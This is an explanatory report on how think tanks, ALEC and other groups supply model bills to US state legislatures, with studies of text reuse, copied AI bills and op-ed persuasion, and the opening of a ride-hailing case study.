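# Think tanks and model bills in US state technology law, from ride-hailing to AI safety

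## How state bills get written and what think tanks add

US state legislatures write much of the country's law on new technology, including rules for ride-hailing companies, self-driving cars, artificial intelligence and children's use of social media. Many of the bills they consider originate with policy institutes, advocacy groups, trade associations or companies. Some start as a *model bill*, a ready-made text that legislators in many states can introduce with small changes. A *think tank*, a non-profit institute that produces policy research and argument, may write a model bill, defend it at a hearing or argue against a rival's bill. The influence of these outside groups depends largely on how much a legislature can do itself.

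### From draft to signature

Every bill needs a sponsor, a member of the legislature who introduces it. The sponsor usually takes an idea, or a finished text from someone else, to the legislature's drafting office, where lawyers fit it to the state's code. A committee may then hold a hearing on the bill or amend it, but a great many bills die because the committee never votes on them. A bill that gets through committee goes to the full chamber and, if it passes, through the same process in the second chamber (only Nebraska has a single chamber). If the chambers pass different versions, they have to agree on one. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. The legislature can override a veto, which in most states takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

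Legislators often do all this in a few months, alongside another job. Wyoming's constitution allows 40 legislative days in odd-numbered years and 20 in even ones (Squire 2017). The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) classifies legislatures as full-time (such as California and New York), hybrid (such as Colorado and Texas) or part-time (such as Montana and Utah). Legislators' average pay is about $89,600 in full-time legislatures, $42,800 in hybrid ones and $21,200 in part-time ones (NCSL 2024). Part-time legislators spend about 57 percent of a full-time job on the work and hybrid legislators about 74 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *Comparison of state legislative salaries*. Staff numbers differ even more. Older NCSL figures, reproduced by the Washington Citizens' Commission on Salaries for Elected Officials, show an average of 1,340 staff in full-time legislatures, 479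 in hybrid ones and 169 in part-time ones, partly because the full-time legislatures are mostly in big states.

Political scientists call the staff, time and money that a legislature has for developing its own legislation its *policy capacity*. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez argued that businesses gain influence where this capacity is low, because they can supply what legislators lack. He studied the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative membership body of state legislators and companies that adopts and circulates model bills. ALEC offers legislators bill text, research on request, expert witnesses and contact with like-minded colleagues. Tommy Thompson, a Wisconsin legislator who later became governor, recalled that he would take ideas home from ALEC meetings, "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine.'"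 Hertel-Fernandez argued that legislators also had to be sympathetic to business already, and he found that conservatives and Republicans were much more likely to sponsor ALEC's bills.

A law the governor has signed may still be blocked, because a higher level of government can bar a lower one from making or enforcing its own rules. This is called *preemption*. Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law. Congress can preempt state rules expressly, with a clause that forbids them on a subject. Courts can also find preemption by implication, where federal regulation leaves no room for state rules or where a company could not obey both. Congress can let states adopt stricter rules by setting a floor, or prevent them from doing so by setting a ceiling. Where Congress has not acted, states are mostly free to legislate, though a court may still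 strike down a state law that violates the Constitution, for instance its guarantee of free speech.

Cities are in a weaker legal position because they get their powers from the state. Although many state constitutions grant them some "home rule", a legislature can usually override a city ordinance by statute. Hertel-Fernandez told Good Authority, a political science site, that ALEC helped to popularise this use of state power against liberal cities, and gave local minimum wages, environmental standards and paid sick leave as examples. ALEC still adopts such models, including one in 2026 that would stop cities and counties from regulating co-owned homes differently from other houses. ALEC also lists federalism among its principles, which is compatible with overriding cities if federalism protects states and not cities. But a company that prefers one state rule to fifty city rules may later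 prefer one federal rule to fifty state rules, which would conflict with that principle.

### Think tanks, lobbies and the tax code

Four kinds of organisation work on state bills, and outsiders easily confuse them. A think tank produces research and arguments, and is called "ideological" if it works from a declared political outlook. An advocacy group campaigns for a cause and tries to mobilise the public. A trade association lobbies for its member companies. A lobbying firm is a business that represents whoever hires it.

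Federal tax law sets many of the limits on lobbying and campaigning by non-profit groups, as Justin Chung (2025) explains in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a report for Congress's research service. Most think tanks are charities under section 501(c)(3). Donors can deduct their gifts, and in return the charity must keep out of election campaigns and may not make lobbying a "substantial part" of its work. Social welfare organisations under section 501(c)(4), which include many advocacy groups, and trade associations under section 501(c)(6) may lobby without limit as long as the lobbying serves their purpose. However, their member companies cannot deduct the share of their dues that goes to lobbying.

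"Substantial" has no fixed meaning, and courts have accepted lobbying shares of between 5 and 20 percent of spending. A charity that wants certainty can choose a numerical test instead. Under the sliding scale in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a think tank that spends $10 million a year may spend up to $650,000 of it on lobbying, and no charity may spend more than $1 million. Fewer than 2 percent of eligible charities have chosen this test, according to a count Chung cites.

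The limits restrict think tanks less than they seem to, because the law defines lobbying narrowly. The definition covers pressing a legislator to introduce a model bill, but not publishing nonpartisan research, testifying at a legislature's official request, or discussing a broad social problem without discussing a specific bill. A think tank can therefore shape the debate around a bill for years while spending little of its lobbying allowance. It can also pair with a 501(c)(4) sister organisation that lobbies openly, an arrangement the Supreme Court pointed to in 1983 when it upheld the limits. The public often cannot find out who paid for this work, because non-profits must report substantial donors only to the tax authorities, who generally keep the names confidential.

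Scholars have tried to explain what makes think tanks influential when they are allowed to lobby so little. The sociologist Thomas Medvetz, in *Think Tanks in America* (2012), placed them between universities, politics, business and the media, borrowing scholarly credentials, political access, money and publicity. A think tank has to keep these in balance, because if it leans too visibly on its donors it loses the scholarly standing that made it useful to them. The political scientist Andrew Rich, in *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (2004), counted more than 300 American think tanks at the end of the twentieth century, up from fewer than 70 in 1970, and many of the new ones were openly ideological. Rich argued that research has its best chance of changing policy early, before legislators have taken sides, but that much think-tank work arrives later and is used to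 defend positions already taken. State capitols may be an exception. Most state legislators win office as conservatives or liberals without a specific agenda, Hertel-Fernandez told Good Authority, and that leaves the early stage unusually open.

An organisation that uses this opening is an *intermediary*. It carries ideas, text, money or contacts between donors or firms and legislators, or from one state to another. It drafts bill text, sends witnesses to hearings, places op-eds in local newspapers and introduces legislators to colleagues in other states who have already passed the bill. It also lends credibility, because a company that asks for lighter regulation is plainly arguing for itself, while an economist at an institute who asks for the same thing appears to be reporting a finding. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, reported that the Mackinac Center, a free-market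 think tank in Michigan, once sent an analyst to an ALEC meeting with three bills on labour unions. One was already law in Michigan, and ALEC's approval would make it available to every other state.

### The networks

Two conservative networks work alongside ALEC. The State Policy Network links free-market think tanks in the states, which supply reports, commentary and testimony, often for bills that ALEC drafts. Americans for Prosperity, which the political network of the industrialists Charles and David Koch created, adds field offices, volunteers and electoral strength. Hertel-Fernandez, who described this division of labour to Good Authority, estimated that Americans for Prosperity had about three million volunteers. ALEC built its close ties with the think tanks deliberately. An early ALEC director opened the organisation's donor list to the State Policy Network's forerunner and brought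 think tanks into ALEC meetings.

The left has tried to build a counterpart at least six times, by Hertel-Fernandez's count. Donors lost interest whenever Democrats regained power in Washington, or they funded new groups that competed with the old ones. The groups that survived tended to work in states that were already progressive. The best-known attempt was ALICE, a library of liberal model bills, which merged with two other groups in 2014 to form the State Innovation Exchange.

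Other sources of model text have official standing. The Uniform Law Commission, founded in 1892, consists of lawyers appointed by the states. It spends several years on a draft, debates it line by line and recommends it only if a majority of the states present, and at least twenty, approve. Its best-known product is the Uniform Commercial Code, the common basis of American sales law, which it wrote jointly with the American Law Institute. The Council of State Governments, a nonpartisan research body, also circulates suggested legislation, and a 2019 investigation by the Center for Public Integrity and two newspapers found more bills based on its models than on ALEC's. NCSL adopts policy positions too. According to its *Policy Process Summary*, only legislators vote on them, with one vote per state. The main difference from ALEC is that companies have no vote.

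### How ALEC adopts a model bill

Conservative activists, including Heritage Foundation co-founder Paul Weyrich, founded ALEC in 1973 to bring companies and state legislators together. ALEC works through task forces, which are standing committees on one subject, each co-chaired by a legislator and a private-sector member. In 2010, a Connecticut state representative and an AT&T representative co-chaired the technology task force, according to the agenda for ALEC's *Telecommunications & Information Technology Task Force Meeting* (2010).

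Amy Kjose's *35 Day Mailing* (2011), a notice to ALEC's civil justice task force that enclosed the May 2009 rulebook, gives the most detailed public account of the procedure. A sponsor had to send a draft to ALEC's staff at least 45 days before a meeting, and the staff had to circulate it at least 35 days before. At the meeting, members could debate and amend the draft. Legislators and private-sector members then voted separately, and the draft needed a majority of those voting in each group. If it passed, it became ALEC policy unless a member of the board of directors asked for a formal review within thirty days. In a review, supporters and opponents split twenty minutes of speaking time, and the board could affirm the draft, reject it or send it back.

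ALEC then circulated the text to its members through publications and conferences. It gave them a reason to use it by preferring legislators who had sponsored its models in their own states when it filled task force seats. Its state chairs, who are legislators, once had a duty of "working to ensure introduction of model legislation", but ALEC had dropped that phrase by 2013, according to KochDocs' *2013 ALEC Bylaws*.

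In 2009 any task force member, including companies, could introduce a draft. Today only legislators can, and only the board, made up entirely of legislators, can approve one, according to ALEC's *American Legislative Exchange Council Transparency and Public Engagement* (2013, updated October 2026). ALEC publishes its adopted models online, and each expires after ten years unless members renew it. The separate votes appear to remain, since InfluenceWatch, a site sympathetic to ALEC, still describes them. At its 2026 annual meeting ALEC approved 74 model policies, 61 of them new, for a library of more than 1,000. A few of the policies concern AI.

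Companies pay for nearly all of this. The Center for Public Integrity reported that ALEC took in $10.3 million in 2016, including $8.9 million from donations and grants. In 2012 the shooting of Trayvon Martin, an unarmed teenager in Florida, drew attention to ALEC's model "Stand Your Ground" law on self-defence. Companies including Walmart and Coca-Cola left, and membership fell. Truthout's *New Guardian Docs Show ALEC Misled Press, Public* (2013) gave the membership figures from leaked internal papers. ALEC's *Membership* page now shows a recovery.

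| Year | Legislators | Legislators' dues | Private members | Private members' dues | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2,200 | – | 280 | – | Truthout |
| 2013 | 1,810 | – | 214 | – | Truthout |
| 2014 | about 2,000 | $50 a year | several hundred | $7,000–$25,000 a year | Hertel-Fernandez |
| 2019 | – | $100 for two years | – | mostly $12,000–$25,000 a year; $5,000 more to join a task force | Center for Public Integrity |
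| 2026 | over 2,000 | $200 for two years | nearly 300 | no public price | ALEC |

ALEC describes its 2,000 legislators as nearly a third of all state legislators. The country has about 7,400, so the share is closer to 27 percent.

Critics say that this arrangement lets companies write the law. A Common Cause official told Education Week (2012) that ALEC "literally turns these legislators into super-lobbyists"; ALEC's education director answered that it is largely a clearinghouse for ideas. A more precise criticism is that companies can veto ALEC proposals, and a 2011 meeting in New Orleans provides a documented example. The US Chamber of Commerce offered the technology task force a resolution supporting federal action against websites that sell counterfeit goods. Legislators voted for it 17 to 1, but the companies split 8 to 8 and it failed. *Leaked Documents Show How Corporations Have Veto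 Power Over ALEC Bills* (2012), published by the advocacy site Republic Report, quoted the minutes.

ALEC defends itself by arguing that legislators have the final say. Only legislators sit on its board, and a model bill has no force until a legislature debates and passes it. "There's no rubber stamp here," its spokesman Bill Meierling told the Center for Public Integrity.

Each account is accurate about a different stage. Companies need legislators' support to make a draft an ALEC model, but they can block one that almost every legislator in the room wants. They block only ALEC's endorsement, since any of the seventeen legislators could still have introduced the same text in their own state. But a part-time legislator with little staff may never do that without the research, witnesses and contacts that come with an ALEC model. The veto therefore mostly affects which ideas reach legislators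 with that support. Drafting also matters, and ALEC's own policy director once acknowledged, in a remark Hertel-Fernandez quotes, that outside sources, companies and lawyers write most of the bills.

### Feasible and durable

A successful state technology law is both feasible and durable. Regulation is *feasible* if a state can pass and enforce it. Passage takes a majority in each chamber and a governor who will sign, or enough votes to override a veto. Enforcement takes an agency or attorney general with the staff to bring cases, and a text that makes clear who must comply. A law is *durable* if its main duties remain in force and have not been repealed, severely weakened by amendment, preempted or struck down in court.

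Neither word is meant as praise. A statute that frees an industry from city rules may last for decades because the companies it covers asked for it, so its long life is weak evidence of whether a state can impose a duty on companies that object. Amended laws are harder to classify. Legislators can postpone a law's start date, or narrow its definition of a covered company until almost no company fits, and leave the title and most of the text in the code. A delay alone does not disqualify a law as durable, but narrowing the definition that far does.

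## What studies show about model bills and op-eds

State records rarely show who outside the legislature wrote a bill, so researchers have relied on leaked documents or on software that compares the wording of bills with that of known model bills. They have been able to run experiments on op-eds, because it is easy to show an article to some people and not to others.

### Which legislators use ALEC's bills

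Hertel-Fernandez's 2014 study used a leaked internal scorecard on which ALEC had recorded the 231 laws that states enacted from its models in 1995. Virginia enacted 21 of them, and the median state enacted three. He combined the scorecard with a 1995 survey in which state legislators described how they spent their time and which interest groups supported them most. The analysis covered 49 states because Kentucky's legislature did not meet that year.

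States enacted more ALEC laws where legislators had little time for policy. Hertel-Fernandez's statistical model predicts about 14 ALEC laws in states where legislators spent the largest share of their time on other work, such as campaigning and helping constituents, and about two where they spent the smallest share. A more typical difference in that share (one standard deviation) corresponds to nearly three more laws. The model also predicts eight laws for the most conservative state and three for the most liberal. States where more legislators named business rather than labour as a strong supporter also enacted more of them, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once he controlled for the economy and public opinion.

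One study looked at 1,236 legislators in ten states. Just over half had introduced or sponsored at least one ALEC bill. ALEC models made up 15 percent of the average legislator's bills but only 3 percent of the median legislator's, so a minority relied on them heavily. Legislators who chaired no committee took about 17 percent of their bills from ALEC, compared with 7 percent for those with three or more leadership posts, who have more staff. About 36 percent of non-Republican legislators had also used an ALEC bill. Patrick Hope, a co-chair of the Progressive Caucus in Virginia's legislature, said that some of his colleagues introduced ALEC bills as ordinary pro-business bills without hearing how they would affect workers.

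Hertel-Fernandez also argued that low capacity and conservatism reinforce each other, but his evidence for this is weaker. His model predicts that the least professional legislature would pass eleven more ALEC laws than the most professional one in the most conservative state, and three more in the most liberal state. But this type of model multiplies effects together, so any factor makes a bigger absolute difference where the expected number of laws is already high. The term he added to detect reinforcement beyond that was 0.008, with a standard error of 0.049, which is indistinguishable from zero.

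The data have other limits, most of which he discusses himself. They cover only 1995, three decades ago. ALEC had some reason to exaggerate its successes, although he checked ten states and could match nearly all of its claims to real laws. The 1995 totals correlate only moderately with ALEC's public scorecard for 2009 (0.43) and weakly with the one for 2008 (0.21). Most importantly, these are correlations. States with part-time legislatures differ from California and New York in many ways, so the data can't show whether Virginia's legislators would have turned ALEC down if they had had more staff.

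### How text matching works

Leaks like this are rare, so most later work looks for *text reuse*, passages that two bills share, as a trace of copying. A small invented example shows the idea. Suppose that a think tank publishes a model bill with this clause:

> A city shall not require a delivery robot company to obtain a license or permit.

The clause has 15 words and therefore ten overlapping sequences of six words: "A city shall not require a", "city shall not require a delivery", and so on to the end. Suppose that a legislator then introduces this:

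> A city or county shall not require a delivery robot company to obtain a license or permit.

The two added words break the first two sequences. The other eight survive, inside a shared run of 13 words. A simple similarity score is the share of the model's six-word sequences that reappear in the bill, which here is eight out of ten, or 80 percent. The same arithmetic gives odd results for two other clauses that a legislator might write:

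| Clause in the bill | Longest shared run | Score | Compared with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city or county shall not require a delivery robot company to obtain a license or permit. | 13 words | 80% | Same rule, extended to counties |
| A city shall require a delivery robot company to obtain a license or permit. | 11 words | 60% | Opposite rule |
| No municipality may make delivery robot firms apply for any form of authorization. | 2 words | 0% | Same rule |

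Deleting "not" reverses the law and still leaves a score of 60. A thorough paraphrase keeps the law and scores nothing.

*Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) used an algorithm that biologists developed to match genetic sequences. It adds points for matching words and subtracts points for each gap or mismatch, so that a small edit does not split a long match in two. If each matching word earns two points and each skipped word loses one, the best match in the robot example skips "or county" and includes all 15 matching words, scoring 28 points, compared with 26 for the unbroken run of 13. Researchers choose the penalties, and lower penalties produce more matches. They also have to discount boilerplate, the procedural language that appears in many bills whatever their subject.

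Linder and colleagues tested their text-similarity scores on about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. Scores were higher between bills whose sponsors had similar ideologies, between bills that NCSL had listed as the same policy, and between bills from states that earlier research had identified as borrowing from each other. Text reuse is therefore a reasonable guide to similar policy across a large collection, though it can be badly misleading about a single clause.

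Newer tools try to catch paraphrase by comparing content. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes a tool that rates AI policies on how far they address a fixed list of subjects, whatever words they use. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) proposes that a language model search bills by meaning and then run the similarity calculations itself. However, shared meaning is weaker evidence of copying than exact wording, because two legislators can reach the same policy independently but are very unlikely to write the same 13 words in the same order.

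### How many bills are copies

Molly Jackman published an early count of bills based on ALEC models in a 2013 article for Brookings, a Washington think tank. She searched a legal database for bills from the 2011–2012 sessions that used wording from 169 of the models. ALEC Exposed, a website run by ALEC's critics, had marked those 169 as the most significant. She found 132 bills in 34 states, and Republicans sponsored more than 90 percent of them. Twelve of the bills (9 percent) became law.

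Jackman called that rate strikingly high because Congress passed less than 2 percent of its bills in the same period. The comparison overstates ALEC's success, since state legislatures usually pass a much larger share of their bills than Congress does. Her sample, however, may have made the rate too low, because critics chose the model bills and picked contentious ones, such as an immigration bill that legislators introduced in 23 states and only Alabama enacted. Less contentious models, such as changes to court procedure, may have passed more often.

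State legislators seem not to use most model bills. Medical Xpress (2016) described a project that compared more than 1,800 models from various lobbying groups with about 550,000 state bills and 200,000 resolutions. Only 360 of the models shared language with a group of bills.

The largest count of copied bills came in 2019 from USA Today and the Arizona Republic, working with the Center for Public Integrity. A dozen reporters who covered state legislatures assembled more than 2,100 models by searching websites and news coverage and interviewing lobbyists. The newspapers then compared these with nearly a million bills, most of them introduced between 2010 and October 2018. To save computing time, they compared a model with a bill only if the two shared a keyword, such as "guns". They reduced words to their roots, so that "walked" matched "walking", and looked for shared strings of at least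 six words. Each matching pair got a score out of 100, based on the length of the longest shared string and the number of shared strings with at least five or at least ten words. The newspapers counted only bills that scored 80 or more, according to the Center for Public Integrity's note on the method.

At least 10,000 bills, about 1 percent of those the journalists searched, passed that test. More than 2,100 of them became law, and more than 4,000 benefited an industry. The journalists estimated that another 10,000 bills below the cut-off were also copies. The first count is a minimum because many groups keep their models private and the test would not detect a paraphrased bill.

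| Count | Period | Bills from models | Enacted | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALEC's own claim, quoted by Hertel-Fernandez | 2009 | 826 | 115 | 14% |
| Jackman | 2011–2012 | 132 | 12 | 9% |
| USA Today and Arizona Republic | 2010–2018 | at least 10,000 | more than 2,100 | about 21% |

The rates differ partly because the collections of model bills differ. The 2019 list included bills from liberal, industry and nonpartisan groups as well as ALEC, and some were uncontroversial, such as those that made it easier for members of the military to vote.

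The Center for Public Integrity later searched for copied bills without using a list of models. It compared nearly 1.2 million bills with each other and found that at least 47,000 shared significant passages with a bill in another state. This method can uncover unpublished models, but reporters still have to find out who wrote the shared text. One reporter found that a bill letting dealers sell recalled used cars, provided they disclosed the recall, came from an industry group called Automotive Trade Association Executives. Legislators had introduced it in 11 states and two states had adopted it, according to the National Press Foundation's *Tracking Copycat Bills*.

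A high similarity score shows only that text was copied. The model bill may have been copied from a law. The ALEC immigration bill in Jackman's data closely resembles an Arizona law, and in the case of the Mackinac Center's union bills, ALEC considered a text that Michigan had already enacted. A sponsor may also have wanted the policy anyway and used the model to save drafting time. In that case, the law would have passed in different words, and the model's author had little influence on the outcome.

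Legislators can sponsor a copied bill without knowing what it says or who wrote it. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania Republican, had his name on 72 copied bills, more than any other state legislator. He was the main sponsor of only one, a workplace smoking ban from a liberal group. He joined the others based on short memos that gave neither the bill's text nor its author, and he told reporters that he would never support one of them, a limit on asbestos lawsuits. Of the more than 50 sponsors the reporters interviewed, half knew that their bill came from a model, while 20 did not know the source or claimed to have written at least part of the text.

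### Copying among AI bills

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025) applied text matching to AI legislation. The study was a joint project of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights advocacy group, and a research centre at Brown University. The researchers gathered bills on AI and automated decisions that legislators introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. They found candidates with a keyword search, then used further tests to remove bills that mentioned the subject only in passing. That left 1,804 bills, 1,564 of them from the states and Washington, D.C., and 240 from Congress. New York had the most, with 176. About 30 percent of the bills dealt mainly with setting up task forces, and another large group covered deepfakes and other AI-generated content.

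The researchers compared these bills with three models: one that the HR software company Workday reportedly developed, one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and ALEC's Model State Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. They measured the similarity of two sentences by how many insertions and deletions it would take to turn one into the other. They classed a bill as "highly similar" to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences, each with ten words or more, matched the bill's text at 80 percent or better.

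| Model | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to mid-April) | Total | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | Congress (5), Illinois, New York, Massachusetts, Washington |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 | Illinois (3), California (2), New York, Washington, Oklahoma, Rhode Island |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas, Utah |

These add up to at most 25 bills, or about 1.4 percent of the total. They come from only three texts, whereas the 2019 investigation found that 2,100 models accounted for about 1 percent of all bills. The two tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a few models appeared unusually often in AI policy, especially in bills on automated decisions.

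Matching a bill's text to a model can also show what legislators left out. The federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 follows the Lawyers' Committee model almost sentence by sentence but omits its entire title on data security. The ACLU had endorsed the federal bill, so it had taken a side in the contest it was studying.

Matches with Workday's model fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025, after The Record, a news site, reported on the model's spread. Pham and colleagues suggest that the coverage and the opposition it drew may have contributed to the drop. That is possible, but the 2025 figure covers only three and a half months, and companies or legislators may have switched to different wording.

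The choice of threshold also affects the results. The Record had linked six state bills to Workday's model. Pham and colleagues confirmed most of these and added one from Oklahoma, but Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 fell short of their ten-sentence threshold. No Colorado bill reached the threshold for any of the three models, although Colorado passed the best-known state law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024. A bill can be related to a model even if its drafters rewrite most of the sentences.

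Several other choices would hide copying. The researchers used only the latest version of each bill, so copied text that a committee had rewritten would no longer match. They cut the 245 bills longer than 5,000 words down to the passages around their keywords, keeping an average of 23 percent of the text. They also left out Puerto Rico's bills, which are in Spanish. They counted bills introduced but did not track how many became law.

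### Do op-eds change minds?

Model bills usually come with supporting material, including press articles. Op-eds are a large part of think tanks' output. Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, published 944 in 2015. Companies and politicians also buy op-eds. Former newspaper editors will write and place one under a client's name for $5,000 to $25,000, according to *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018).

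Their study is the best direct test of whether such articles persuade, but Cato had an interest in the answer. Ekins and Kirby worked there, and Cato paid the participants, though it let the researchers publish whatever they found. Cato scholars wrote four of the five op-eds in the experiment, and Senator Rand Paul wrote the fifth. All five argued for libertarian positions, on rail spending, climate change, a flat tax, veterans' health care and the value of Wall Street.

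The researchers recruited 3,571 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. They randomly assigned each person to read one of the five op-eds or none, then asked everyone the same policy questions. They repeated the questions 10 and 30 days later without showing the op-ed again. A parallel experiment tested four of the op-eds on 2,181 people the researchers called elites, including journalists, academics, lobbyists, bankers, congressional staff, and state policymakers and their staff. This group had one follow-up survey, after 10 days.

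In the Mechanical Turk sample, every op-ed moved its readers towards the author's view, by between 0.43 and 0.92 points on a seven-point scale. When all the questions on each topic were included, the average effect was 0.52 standard deviations in that sample and 0.28 among the elites. Those are the corrected figures from the *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, which changed none of the conclusions. Among the elites, the veterans op-ed had no detectable effect on the main question. Opinions on other topics hardly shifted, which suggests that readers were responding to the arguments and not just drifting towards libertarian answers.

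About half of the effect had gone after 10 days, but almost all of the rest remained at day 30. The study's explanation is that an op-ed brings a subject to mind, which wears off, and also supplies information, which lasts longer. Both Democrats and Republicans shifted their views, though Democrats shifted less on average (0.58 points against 0.88 in the Mechanical Turk sample).

Coppock and colleagues estimated that an op-ed in a national newspaper costs between 50 cents and three dollars for each mind it changes. The estimate assumes that about 400,000 people read each article, and it uses the immediate effect, so a lasting change would cost roughly twice as much. An op-ed that reaches 0.2 percent of adults and changes the minds of one in ten readers would move national opinion by only 0.02 percentage points.

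Real readers also skip articles that bore or annoy them, which participants in an experiment cannot easily do, so the authors say their estimates may be an upper bound. The earlier field experiments they review found smaller effects. When researchers sent Virginia residents free copies of the Washington Post or the Washington Times, the newspapers made little difference to opinions about political events, although both increased support for the Democratic candidate for governor. Repetition over years may change opinion more than any single article. *Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion* compared attitudes to Europe in Merseyside, the area around Liverpool, with those elsewhere in northern England over three decades. A long boycott in Merseyside had cut readers off from Britain's most widely read newspaper, and the study found that the newspaper's sustained campaign had influenced public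 opinion.

None of this shows that op-eds change votes in a legislature. The elite experiment comes closest because it included people who work for legislators, but it measured their attitudes in a survey. The sample was also far from representative, since only about 7 percent of the 32,498 people emailed took part. Earlier work cited by Coppock and colleagues found that legislators pass op-eds around to persuade colleagues, so an article could matter by reaching a few members of the right committee, even if it didn't move the public. Researchers have not tested this with a real bill, and doing so would be difficult because the groups that place an op-ed usually lobby or testify at the same time.

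The experiment also did not test how readers would respond to an op-ed if they knew who had paid for it. Participants saw the author's name and institution, as newspaper readers would, but not the institution's donors. Hidden payments do occur. In 2005 the columnist Doug Bandow resigned from Cato after admitting that the lobbyist Jack Abramoff had paid him to write op-eds that favoured Abramoff's clients. No one knows how common such payments are, because they become public only when someone reveals them.

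Legislative hearings provide better evidence of undisclosed interests. Mark Behrens, a lawyer, testified in at least 13 states for ALEC's model bill on asbestos lawsuits, which makes victims seek compensation from special trusts before they can sue a company. He co-chaired the ALEC task force responsible for the subject and was a paid consultant to an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce. The Colorado senator who called him as an expert told reporters he had not known about Behrens's work for the Chamber. Behrens said he had to be honest whoever he was there for. The bill became law in 12 states, but Colorado rejected it twice.

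### Capture or learning

Critics of model bills call what these studies found *capture*, meaning that private interests have taken over a public function. In their view, companies write laws for their own benefit and legislators sign them without understanding them. Defenders reply that states have always borrowed from one another, and that a tested text is safer than one an overworked legislator writes alone. This is the old idea of the states as laboratories of democracy, in which one state tries a policy and others adopt it if it works. Allison Anderman, a lawyer at a gun-control group that opposes ALEC, told the 2019 investigators that model bills are "how all laws are written."

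Small groups also use model bills. The Repair Association, which represents people who fix electronics, wrote models that would make manufacturers share parts and manuals with independent shops. Legislators introduced more than 50 such bills in at least 23 states in about five years. Apple, John Deere and other manufacturers opposed them, and by late 2019 every one had failed, though New York and several other states have since passed repair laws. Model bills are therefore easy to get, but the resources to pass or stop one are much less evenly distributed.

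Partisan patterns offer some evidence for the critics' view. Linder and colleagues found that bills by Republican legislators in different states resemble each other more than bills by Democrats do. One would expect this if conservative networks such as ALEC are better at distributing text. The idea that legislators learn from other states fits the pattern less well, unless Republicans learn only from each other.

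State advice on AI in schools looks quite different, and is close to the textbook picture of states learning from their peers. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines documents from the education departments of 35 states and Puerto Rico. The topics they covered had no detectable relationship with the state's party politics, school spending or population, although 36 documents are too few to rule out a modest one. States cited each other, especially early movers such as Oregon and Washington, and Wisconsin labelled some of its material as "borrowed from" Washington.

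Yet 78 percent of the documents also cited TeachAI, a non-profit, and some states reproduced its model guidance almost word for word. No document credited parents as contributors, and only five credited students. One outside group can therefore shape policy in many states even when they borrow openly and the issue is not contentious. Whether that is a problem depends on how good the template is and whether anyone checked it. Because the documents are non-binding, companies have less reason to fight over them than over a law with penalties.

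The same bill can fit both accounts, because a sponsor may learn from a model that serves its author's interests, and may be right to adopt it. The good cases differ from the bad mostly in whether the legislators knew who wrote the text and heard from someone who disagreed with it, which a similarity score doesn't measure. Some critics want disclosure. Dawn Penich-Thacker of Save Our Schools Arizona, which fought a school voucher programme that ALEC wrote, told the Center for Public Integrity that the public should know when lawmakers advance bills by outsiders. A disclosure rule would have helped Murt, who did not know whose bills he was sponsoring, but it would do less for Hope's colleagues in Virginia, who had no staff to tell them what the other side would say.

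## Ride-hailing laws, 2013 to today

Between 2014 and 2018, 49 states passed laws on ride-hailing, and most of the laws gave Uber and Lyft the terms they wanted. Model bills circulated for much of that time, and one think tank studied the subject early. Researchers have read emails between the companies and legislators, which give better evidence than usual of who wrote the laws.

### From city taxi rules to state law

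Uber opened in San Francisco in 2010 as an app for booking licensed limousines. In 2012 Lyft and a smaller company, Sidecar, began matching passengers with ordinary people driving their own cars, and Uber followed with UberX. Cities had regulated taxis for decades, usually by licensing drivers, setting fares and capping the number of cabs. The new companies argued that those rules did not apply to them because they sold software, not transport.

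In most cities, ride-hailing companies simply started operating. Officials in Austin, Houston, St. Louis and elsewhere ordered them to stop. Pennsylvania's utilities commission sought $11.3 million from Uber for more than 120,000 violations and settled for $3.5 million, according to *Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery et al., 2018), a report critical of Uber from the National Employment Law Project (NELP), a workers' rights group, and the Partnership for Working Families. In Philadelphia, Uber promised to pay its drivers' fines, and ten months after its illegal launch it had more than 12,000 drivers there. It also used a program called Greyball to identify officials who were ordering rides to catch its drivers, and to deny those officials cars.

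By the time a city was ready to write rules, ride-hailing had customers who wanted to keep it. In March 2014, Seattle capped each company at 150 drivers on the road at a time. The companies spent more than $1.5 million collecting signatures for a referendum, and the city dropped the cap.

In August 2013, before any of the model bills existed, North Carolina barred its cities from licensing "digital dispatching services" or setting their prices. California's utilities commission adopted statewide rules the next month, and Colorado passed the first full ride-hailing statute in June 2014. *Uber Politics*, a doctoral dissertation (Rosebrook 2019), includes a table of when each state passed its first law. Two states did so in 2014, 26 in 2015, 14 in 2016, six in 2017 and one in 2018. Only Oregon had no law.

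### The insurance gap

The companies' weak point was insurance. Most personal car policies exclude accidents that happen while the driver is carrying paying passengers. Commercial cover cost about $8,000 to $10,000 a year, roughly ten times as much as a personal policy, according to *Blurred Lines*, Lehmann's October 2014 study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington.

The hardest case was a driver with the app on but no passenger. On New Year's Eve 2013, such a driver struck and killed six-year-old Sophia Liu in San Francisco. Uber said he was not providing services on its system at the time. Her father sued, arguing that Uber profited from every logged-in driver because passengers could see nearby cars on the app.

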